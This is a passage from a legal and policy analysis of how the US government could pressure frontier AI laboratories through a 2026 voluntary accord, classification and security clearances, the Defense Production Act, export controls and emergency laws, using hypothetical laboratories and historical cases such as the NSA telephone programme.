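Some central instruments come without a threat. On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's decision, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing.

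Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

Like the January memorandum, the accord puts the same commitments to several competing companies at once. But a company that breaks the accord's commitments does not breach a contract or lose any payment. The accord also asks companies to supervise themselves more closely, whereas the memorandum told suppliers to remove limits on what the government may do. An outside auditor could make a faction's work harder, because it would add people who might notice missing logs or a strange change to a model.

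Whether the accord gives the government more leverage over the companies depends on who chooses the auditors and who reads their reports. If each company's board picks its own, the government would have to pressure six auditors separately. If Clayton's office had to approve them, or all six companies hired the same firm, the government would have another shared point of pressure. The accord is voluntary, but that might not protect a company that wanted to leave. Trump turned most of the government away from Anthropic in an afternoon without a new law, and any company that signed the accord knew that when it decided whether to attend the ceremony.

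## How classification and security clearances bind performers

The public could follow Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because the company was free to publish its objections and the government had to file its records in open court. If the contract terms had been classified, anyone at Anthropic who described them to a reporter would have risked prison. A government that pays six laboratories can classify much of their work, and it also chooses who may keep doing it.

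### Who may classify information

President Obama signed the current classification rules in December 2009. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), gives the power to classify information to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials who receive it in writing. They choose among Confidential, Secret and Top Secret according to the damage they expect from disclosure. A president can replace the order without asking Congress, but none had done so by August 2026, when ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still treated it as the governing order.

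Officials can classify information only on certain subjects, such as weapons, intelligence and scientific matters related to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or somebody must have produced it for the government. Funding a project therefore widens what the agency can keep secret. Officials ordinarily have no power to classify a model that laboratory A trains with its investors' money, but they may be able to classify the same model if the agency pays laboratory C to train it, because C is producing it for the government.

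The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A laboratory that suspects this has to complain first to the agency that classified its work, and must keep the information secret while it waits for a decision. Under the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's rules for contractors, that agency has "exclusive responsibility" for classification guidance. If the agency has not answered a formal challenge after 120 days, the laboratory can appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines.

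The power to release secrets can be just as useful to a faction. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president gave one official, Bill Pulte, permission to declassify whatever he chose, and that a former official feared people could die as a result. Someone with that freedom could release documents that embarrass a laboratory while withholding those that would clear it.

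### How companies and people get clearances, and lose them

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a laboratory cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The laboratory must also be organised under American law, be free of excessive foreign influence and, in the government's judgment, pose no "unacceptable risk" to national security. The same rules cover grants that involve classified work, so university laboratories E and F would need clearances too.

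A laboratory can get a facility clearance only after certain people there have personal clearances, including the senior management official responsible for its classified work and the employees in charge of security and insider threats. Federal regulations (eCFR) require key managers to hold clearances at the same level as the facility. Each researcher on the project needs a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the particular information. Foreign citizens can get only a limited authorisation, in rare cases, and it does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information. An AI laboratory with many foreign researchers would therefore lose their help on secret work, whatever they thought of the agency's requests.

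The government can revoke a laboratory's facility clearance if the laboratory is unable or unwilling to protect secrets. It can also invalidate the clearance, which stops the laboratory from bidding for new classified contracts and lets it continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. Finally, it can terminate the clearance if the laboratory no longer needs access. If C has no other classified work, the agency can cause a termination by letting C's agreement lapse, without accusing C of anything.

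Courts review these decisions very little. The leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check only matters such as whether the job really needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how someone will behave, a judgment outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. The same reasoning could apply just as easily to a laboratory.

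Constitutional claims can still succeed. In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at several law firms with ties to his opponents. Four firms sued, and federal judges struck down all four orders as unconstitutional, although the government appealed. Nine other firms made agreements with the president to have such orders lifted or to avoid them. The four that sued could cite grievances the president had published. A laboratory whose clearance lapsed without publicity, on the ground that it posed an unacceptable risk, would have much less evidence to show a judge.

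### Laws that reach private knowledge

Two older laws can impose secrecy even on work the government did not pay for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept a revised version. Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their key materials and the use of those materials to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it unless the government has declassified it, so lawyers call it "born secret". According to the manual for contractors, the Department of Energy may classify Restricted Data that private parties have generated. The eCFR sets out the department's own procedures for clearing people to see it.

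In 1979, the government used the 1954 Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. A judge granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. As a result, no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows this use of the law. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI, so most of what laboratory B discovers could not be born secret. The Act might still apply if B's model worked out something about warhead design.

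Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold a patent if the head of an interested agency thinks that publishing the invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may not disclose the invention while the order lasts. This applies "even to privately-generated inventions that the government does not own or control", according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has tracked the orders for years.

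The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces patent office figures showing 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The office had issued 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, nearly three times as many as the year before. None of the new orders were imposed on private inventors with no government ties. The latest count, for the 2025 financial year, is probably 6,543. *Breaking Silence* (Rehan, 2026), a promotional page for a self-published book, gives this figure and credits the Federation's data. A video transcript, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same total and reports that 18 orders that year were imposed on private inventors.

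The government does not publish its current criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect. But the law applies only when someone files for a patent, so an AI laboratory can avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret.

### The six laboratories under secrecy

Suppose the faction again wants all six laboratories to delete their records of use, but this time it classifies the request. Laboratory B's chief executive, who is also its senior management official, refuses. If the government suspends her clearance, B must immediately stop her from seeing anything secret, and it must put somebody else in the cleared role or risk losing its facility clearance. She might keep her position and salary but lose any right to know what B's staff are doing for the agency. A large company such as A could limit the damage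 by doing its secret work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. C does little besides secret work, so its board might have to replace its chief executive. In practice the government would have a say in who runs the company, even though it owned no shares.

Robert Oppenheimer's case shows how revoking a security clearance can remove someone who gives unwelcome advice. He was still advising the Atomic Energy Commission on nuclear weapons when it suspended his clearance in December 1953. The charges included old communist associations and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the rival laboratory at Livermore, testified against him. The commission voted four to one to revoke the clearance in June 1954, the day before his contract expired. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Department of Energy cancelled that decision because the process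 had been unfair.

Secrecy would also prevent the laboratories from comparing requests. B's lawyers could not ask E's whether it had received the same request, because E's lawyers might have no need to know. The agency could send six slightly different versions and let each laboratory believe that the other five had agreed. By contrast, all nine universities offered the administration's compact in 2025 could see the others decline it.

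In the earlier estimate, ten people at each laboratory each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing the order, so the chance that somebody did was about 70 per cent. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, that chance falls to about 11 per cent. If the agency also tells only two people at each laboratory, it falls to about 2 per cent. These figures are invented too, but secrecy plausibly has both effects, because it makes talking more dangerous and gives officials a respectable reason to tell fewer people.

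If B went to court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. This sometimes ends the case. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government defeated a suit over identification software this way. Reporters might never hear of B's refusal, and most members of Congress would have no access to the programme.

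This secrecy would make it harder for the faction to deter other companies. Anthropic's punishment frightened other companies because they could see it. A punishment known only to the company punished does not deter another company unless the agency tells that company about it, which creates another witness.

### The telephone companies after September 2001

Something close to this happened to American telephone companies. In October 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without warrants and to collect records of who called whom. The NSA needed the companies' help and approached them separately.

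*USA Today* reported in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given call records to the NSA and that Qwest, which served 14 mostly western states, had refused. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and seven weeks later the newspaper said it could not confirm that either had contracted to supply the records in bulk. Lawmakers told the newspaper that MCI, which Verizon had since bought, had taken part. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, leaked in 2013, identifies the companies only by letters. Three of them gave the NSA potential access to about four-fifths of the international calls entering or leaving the country. Lawyers at some of the other companies the NSA approached decided against helping.

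The companies that helped received regular letters assuring them that the programme was legal. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, every letter said that the president had authorised it, and all but one said that the attorney general had found it lawful. In the exception, from the spring of 2004, the White House counsel vouched for the programme after the Justice Department's leaders had refused to certify it. No company is known to have stopped helping because of the change. Each company had only the letters to rely on, and none could ask the others how they interpreted them.

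Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, refused to hand over the records because the NSA had no warrant and did not want to seek one from the surveillance court, according to his lawyer's statement. Nacchio concluded that doing so would break the privacy rules in telecommunications law. Unnamed sources told *USA Today* that the NSA had hinted that Qwest might lose future classified work.

Nacchio later made a stronger claim in court papers released in October 2007. He said that the NSA had asked for something he thought illegal at a meeting on 27 February 2001, and had then denied Qwest contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He had a strong motive to say so, because a jury had convicted him of insider trading that April, and expecting secret contracts would have helped explain his optimism about Qwest when he sold his shares. The trial judge excluded much of the classified evidence,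 so the jury never weighed the claim, and the released papers were heavily blacked out. The alleged meeting also took place more than six months before the September 11 attacks, so even if he was right, the NSA did not deny the contracts to punish Qwest for refusing the requests that came after the attacks.

Qwest's refusal partly protected its own customers, but the NSA could still collect calls through other companies. The refusal also remained secret for more than four years. *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The best-known witness from inside a company, the retired AT&T technician Mark Klein, came forward only after that. Klein had no clearance and had worked out the purpose of a secret room in San Francisco partly from its wiring documents.

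Customers then filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies. In July 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified one of several facts. One was that the company had acted on a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. Another was that the company had not helped at all. The government could keep secret which of these applied. A judge dismissed the main group of cases in 2009.

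The immunity law retroactively protected companies that had complied, but gave Qwest nothing for having refused. Its supporters argued that a company should not face ruin for trusting its government after a terrorist attack, and that without protection no company would help in the next emergency. That is a fair point about the companies' good faith, but Laboratory C's lawyers could still reasonably conclude that a letter from a senior official would protect the company if it complied, and that no law would replace the income it lost by refusing.

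### The checks that also work in secret

Defenders of secret programmes reply that programmes hidden from the public can still be overseen. Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside their own departments. The House and Senate intelligence committees can question officials behind closed doors, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears surveillance requests in secret. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff and contractors take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general.

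These checks did little during the first years of the telephone programme. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002. Until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew. The White House told a handful of congressional leaders, including Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. In July 2003 he sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities, and kept a sealed copy.

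The most effective resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004, James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme, and he and other senior officials prepared to resign. President Bush then changed parts of the programme. Unlike any telephone company, Comey had access to the whole programme and the legal opinions behind it.

The surveillance court began approving the bulk collection of call records in 2006. In 2009, one of its judges found that the NSA had repeatedly broken the court's limits and had described its own practices inaccurately. He temporarily required the agency to get approval for individual searches. The court could discipline the agency once it learned of a problem, but it learned of this one from the government. Edward Snowden exposed the collection in June 2013. Later that year, another of the court's judges noted that no company had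 ever challenged an order to hand over the records in bulk. In 2015, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection.

Yahoo fought a different set of orders. In 2007 it refused to carry out surveillance without individual warrants, and it lost in the secret court the following year. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The judges heard Yahoo's arguments in full, but the company could not tell its customers that it had objected, and the public did not learn its name until 2013. The intelligence agencies now publish yearly statistics. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* describes a rise in the number of foreign targets in 2025, but target counts do not show whether any company objected.

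Lawful whistleblowing has a mixed record. In 2019, an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence first withheld the complaint, but it reached Congress and led to Trump's impeachment. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped a government investigation into a wasteful NSA programme and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped the serious charges a year later.

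Some of these checks have since weakened. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. On 20 November 2026, Trump signed an order on contractors' dealings with Congress. *'Nothing to see here'* (McAfee, 2026) reports that contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also follow its instructions on withholding communications it considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts and being debarred. If a committee asked laboratory B whether it had received an improper request, the laboratory would have to tell the White House immediately, and the White House could try to limit the answer.

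The surveillance court would probably not help the six laboratories, because it hears cases about surveillance, and an order to delete a model's usage records would not need its approval.

A stronger reply is that most frontier AI work is unclassified. Laboratories A and B sell their models to the public, employ people without clearances and can describe most of what they do. But the government has begun to bring some secrecy into this work. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that an order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for examining the security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) describes the benchmarks the order creates as classified. There are good reasons to hide a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, but a laboratory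 may find it hard to dispute a bad result publicly if it cannot describe the test.

The protection unclassified work gives depends on what a laboratory sells. If an official had A alter the model it sells to everyone, thousands of customers and uncleared employees could notice the change. C's finished model runs only on the agency's classified network, where most of C's engineers could not inspect it.

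## What the Defense Production Act and other emergency powers can compel

So far, the government has mostly had power over laboratories that want its money, contracts or secrets. Emergency laws can also bind laboratories that want none of these. The broadest is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Hegseth threatened to use to make Anthropic drop its two limits on Claude. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the law allows such an order.

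Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, when the Truman administration needed supplies for the Korean War. Three of its seven original parts, called titles, remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I puts government orders ahead of a company's other work. Title III pays for new production. Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including the power to demand information.

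### Priority orders and allocations

Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and to perform it before its other work. Presidents have delegated this power to several departments, which use it by giving contracts a priority rating. Companies must do rated work before unrated work, and top-rated work before other rated work. A company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order. If it accepts, it must demand the same priority from its own suppliers.

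Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 financial years, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone. That is about 1,000 a day, so most must be routine. If the agency had this delegated power, the director of the six-laboratory programme could send every laboratory a rated order in one morning without involving the president.

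Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and this power can affect a whole industry at once. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can make a company reserve capacity for the government, stop producing something or use its facilities for a different purpose. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. A similar order might make all six laboratories reserve computing power for the agency or, more controversially, stop serving some customers. A faction could use such an order to cut its opponents off from advanced AI.

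Congress set a stricter test for controlling a material's "general distribution". The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of using Title I at all. But the statute's wording ties them to general distribution, so an order for a single contract probably does not need them.

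"National defense" is also a flexible term. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have kept expanding the term to subsidise industries they favour.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Laboratory A could easily afford the fine, but the threat of prison might persuade its chief executive to obey. The government can also ask a judge to order the company to comply. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so although an order could make laboratory B accept a contract, it could not stop B's researchers from resigning.

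### Money and information

Under Title III, the government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of something it needs for defence. It can also install its own equipment in a private plant. A laboratory can refuse all of this, so Title III mainly gives the government more funding leverage. If laboratory C accepted government-owned chips, for example, the agency could threaten to take them back.

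The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, and that the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. That request is 38 times the combined ceiling of the four AI agreements of 2025, though its main items were chemicals, critical materials and munitions.

The Trump administration has recently used Title III mostly for energy. On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Four days later, Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarised a finding that oil production and refining are essential to national defence. The finding waives some of the law's requirements and authorises the Secretary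 of War to finance projects. A data centre for military AI would presumably count as national defence if a gas pipeline does.

Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Refusal carries the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. President Biden applied this power to AI developers in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. Any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to report on the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests, whether or not it had a government contract. Critics argued that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industrial capacity, not continuous supervision of a technology, but no company is known to have sued. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

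The order did not require anyone to change a model. It would have made it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model, but a faction could use the same power to find out which laboratory had the strongest model and how well that model was guarded.

### Protection for companies that obey

Section 707 of the DPA provides that no person "shall be held liable for damages or penalties" that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Its ordinary purpose is sensible, since a commercial customer should not be able to sue a factory for a late delivery that a rated order caused.

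However, the section makes it safer to obey an improper order than to refuse it. A laboratory that obeys a DPA order is protected from the start, whereas the telephone companies that helped the NSA had to wait until 2008 for Congress to protect them. Even an informal request may provide this protection. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late after officials informally asked it to put military work first. An appeals court held in 1976 that the DPA covered such requests, so the company could use them to excuse the delays.

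The protection in section 707 has limits. Makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, settled with veterans who said it had harmed them, and two of the companies then asked the government for reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, holding that section 707 gives a company a defence in court but does not oblige the government to cover its losses. A judge might also hesitate to apply the section to a laboratory that had knowingly helped with a serious crime.

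### Agreements among competitors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.

In June 2026, after the war with Iran had used up many American missiles, Trump authorised the Pentagon to set up such agreements among weapons makers. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who wanted "the collective wisdom of all the assembled companies" on supply problems. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the plan took nine months to prepare and would let companies cooperate in ways that might otherwise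 count as anti-competitive.

An agreement among the six laboratories could help them respond to the theft of a model or share warnings about a dangerous flaw. It could also counteract some effects of secrecy, because lawyers who meet regularly are more likely to discover that the agency has sent them all the same odd request. But the agency would attend the meetings, and laboratories used to making decisions together might also give in to it as a group.

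Joint resistance without such an agreement might be illegal. In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, that this broke antitrust law, even though the buyer was a government. Laboratories that refused a contract term on principle would have a better defence than the lawyers, who wanted more money, but a cautious lawyer might still advise each laboratory to decide alone. The government can choose whether to approve an agreement that would protect them.

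### The expiry date and the bill to change the law

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The temporary provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the stopgap funding law that blocked the new grant rules also extended them to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026).

| Part of the DPA | What it covers | Due to expire on 11 December 2026? |
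|---|---|---|
| Title I | Priority orders and allocations | Yes, except a section that restricts wage and price controls |
| Title III | Loans, purchases and subsidies | Yes |
| Section 705 | Reports and inspections | Unclear |
| Section 707 | Protection for companies that comply | No |
| Section 708 | Agreements among competitors | No |
| Section 721 | Review of foreign investment | No |

It is unclear whether the president could still use section 705 after the Act expires. The section's own wording allows its use for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the expiry clause does not list it among the permanent sections.

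When most of the DPA lapsed on 30 September 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but companies still had to perform the rated contracts they had already signed. Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably even place new orders under umbrella contracts that were already rated. If the agency had rated its agreements with the six laboratories before a lapse, the lapse might make little difference to them.

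Congress ended that lapse in November 2025. An earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War.

As of 30 November 2026, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap funding law seemed inevitable, but such a law extends the Act only if Congress adds a clause to do so. The House had already voted to renew the Act through 2031 in its annual defence bill, which passed 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future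 uncertain.

A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. At present, the president can use priority orders whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill, he could use them only to deal with a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in April by 41 votes to none.

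This limit would be weaker than it sounds, because a president can declare a national emergency alone. Dozens of declarations remain in force, some decades old, and Congress can end one only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. President Biden declared one in 2023 over rival countries' progress in technologies that included AI. The president would still have to name an emergency publicly under the new condition, and a judge could ask whether the order was related to it.

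The bill would also transfer many Title III decisions from the president to other officials. It would let the DPA fund carry over up to $2 billion in unspent money, up from $750 million, and would no longer require Congress to approve some larger projects. More officials would have to agree before money was spent, but they all work for the executive branch, so a faction at the top could still replace those who objected.

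### Whether an order can demand a different model

Title I clearly lets the government get priority over other customers for something a laboratory already sells. If laboratory A offers a model to hospitals and banks, the agency can demand service before either of them. Lawyers can disagree about whether the agency could also make A supply the model on terms A has rejected, or make A change the model.

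| What the order demands | If Title I covers only priority | If Title I covers anything a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the agency first, on the usual terms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Supply the same model without the usage policy | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Retrain the model so that it stops refusing | Not allowed | Allowed, if the laboratory has the staff and computers |
| Hand over the weights | Not allowed | Possibly allowed as an allocation |

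The Commerce Department's regulations support the narrower reading. A company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what was ordered. It must not charge the government more than similar customers. These rules give the government priority and equal treatment, but not a right to design its own product. A usage policy that every customer accepts looks like a regular term of sale, and a model without safeguards looks like a product A does not sell.

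The DPA's history is another reason for a court to hesitate before reading a power to requisition property into the word "allocate". The original Title II let the president requisition property and pay for it afterwards, but Congress let that title expire in 1953.

Supporters of the broader reading can point to the statute, which lets the president require a contract from anyone he finds "capable" of performing it, whether or not they already sell the product. The Commerce Department can also change its regulations without asking Congress. A laboratory that negotiates separate terms with each government customer may struggle to say what its regular terms are. Anthropic had already given the Pentagon a looser policy than it gave its other customers, so the government could say it was only asking for different terms on the same product.

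Several past uses of the law give the broader reading some support. In the 1960s, companies made Agent Orange under DPA orders and to a formula the government prescribed, although several of them already sold its ingredients as weedkillers. In January 2001, President Clinton ordered natural gas suppliers to keep serving Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility they feared could not pay. The suppliers had to deal with a customer on terms they had rejected, but they were selling their ordinary product, and President Bush let the order end within weeks.

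The ventilator orders of 2020 seem to be the furthest the government has gone in using these powers. On 27 March, early in the coronavirus pandemic, President Trump told his health secretary to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which the company had never sold. In April, the government gave it a rated contract worth $489 million for 30,000 ventilators, and the company delivered them by September. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a specialist firm, Ventec, before Trump's order. The case shows that a reluctant president can argue about price and speed with a manufacturer that is willing to make the product, but it doesn't show what happens if the manufacturer refuses to make it at all.

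The All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work, offers a closer comparison for retraining. In February 2016, prosecutors used it to obtain a magistrate judge's order that Apple write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that Congress had never authorised such an order and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case about six weeks later. A judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drugs case.

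The government's case is therefore strongest for requiring a company to fill its orders first, and weakest for requiring retraining or taking the model's weights. A court could rule either way on an order to supply an unchanged model without its usage policy. Because that policy is only a promise, removing it would require no new code, and a judge might treat the dispute as one about contract terms. Retraining would require skilled staff to make something they had deliberately avoided making. If the company's objection was moral or political, it could also make a free-speech claim.

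The president could not easily fill a gap in the DPA with his general powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised his order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and weakest when acting against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

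*Youngstown* would help a laboratory if the government seized its weights without statutory authority, but not if the DPA authorised the order, because the president would then be acting with Congress's approval. The dispute would therefore depend on how a court read Title I, and judges may read it broadly in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit's deference to the military in Anthropic's case suggests.

### Export controls and other emergency laws

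The government cannot use export controls to make a laboratory supply anything, but it can use them to punish one that refuses. Under a 2018 law with no expiry date, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a technology abroad, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export, so a laboratory could lose the help of many of its researchers as well as its foreign customers. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company challenging one would mainly have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

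In October 2026, a Pentagon official said he would use export controls on uncooperative laboratories. The Pentagon does not issue export licences, so he would need the Commerce Department's cooperation or an instruction from the president. Openly using the controls as punishment would also risk a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won in San Francisco. The controls are still a serious threat to companies that do not need the agency's money. Laboratory A, which has customers and researchers from all over the world, could lose far more from an export rule than Laboratory C, which sells almost everything to the agency.

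The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it against a laboratory's foreign investors, suppliers or customers, but a company with only American owners and customers would be harder to reach. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the Court will not read every emergency power broadly.

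The Selective Service Act of 1948, best known for military conscription, is harsher in that it lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses an order. The order must be for articles that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. The government relied on this law, among others, to get supplies during the Gulf War, when the DPA had lapsed. No court has decided whether a trained model is an "article". A model that a laboratory also sells to the public would be hard to describe as exclusively military, but C's might qualify.

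### How quickly a court could stop an order

A single demand for information could bind every developer, as Executive Order 14110 did. Rated orders go to companies separately, but an agency could issue six identical ones on the same day. A laboratory would have little reason to expect a judge to block an order that only demanded priority, but an order to remove safeguards would probably lead to a lawsuit.

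None of the orders below relied on Title I, but they give some idea of how quickly judges respond when a president uses emergency or national security powers against private companies.

| President's order | Time to first ruling against it | When it stopped applying |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of steel mills, April 1952 | 3 weeks | After 8 weeks |
| Ban on TikTok in app stores, August 2020 | 7 weeks | It never took effect |
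| Emergency tariffs, February 2025 | 16 weeks | After just over a year |
| Ban on Anthropic, February 2026 | 4 weeks | After about 4 weeks |

Higher courts let the steel and tariff orders continue during the appeals, even though the first courts had ruled against them. A laboratory might therefore win its first ruling quickly and still have to comply for months.

B could avoid some of this by refusing first. The DPA does not let officials seize a model themselves, so if B rejected the order, the government would have to prosecute B or ask a judge to enforce the order. Apple took this approach in 2016 and never wrote the software the FBI wanted for unlocking an iPhone. But B's executives would risk prison if they refused and had misread the law, while section 707 would protect them from liability if they complied.

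Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA* in 2025, an injunction has normally protected only the parties that sued. If B won in California, the agency could keep enforcing the same order against C until C won its own case or an appeals court settled the question for both.

A delay in a court ruling also does more harm with software than with steel. In 1952 the government could return the mills to their owners. If a laboratory hands over a model and officials copy it, a judge who finds the order illegal a month later can tell them to delete the copies, but will have difficulty checking that they did. If each of the six laboratories independently has a 10 per cent chance of complying before a judge rules, a faction that needs only one model has about a 47 per cent chance of getting it, even if all six are right about the law.

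## How shared chips, clouds and data centres tie performers together

A laboratory that wins a court case against the government still needs computing capacity to train and run its models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for months, and most laboratories get at least some of that capacity from other companies. The government can therefore put pressure on a laboratory through its suppliers. Because several laboratories use the same suppliers, one government order to a supplier can affect them all.

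### Who supplies the laboratories

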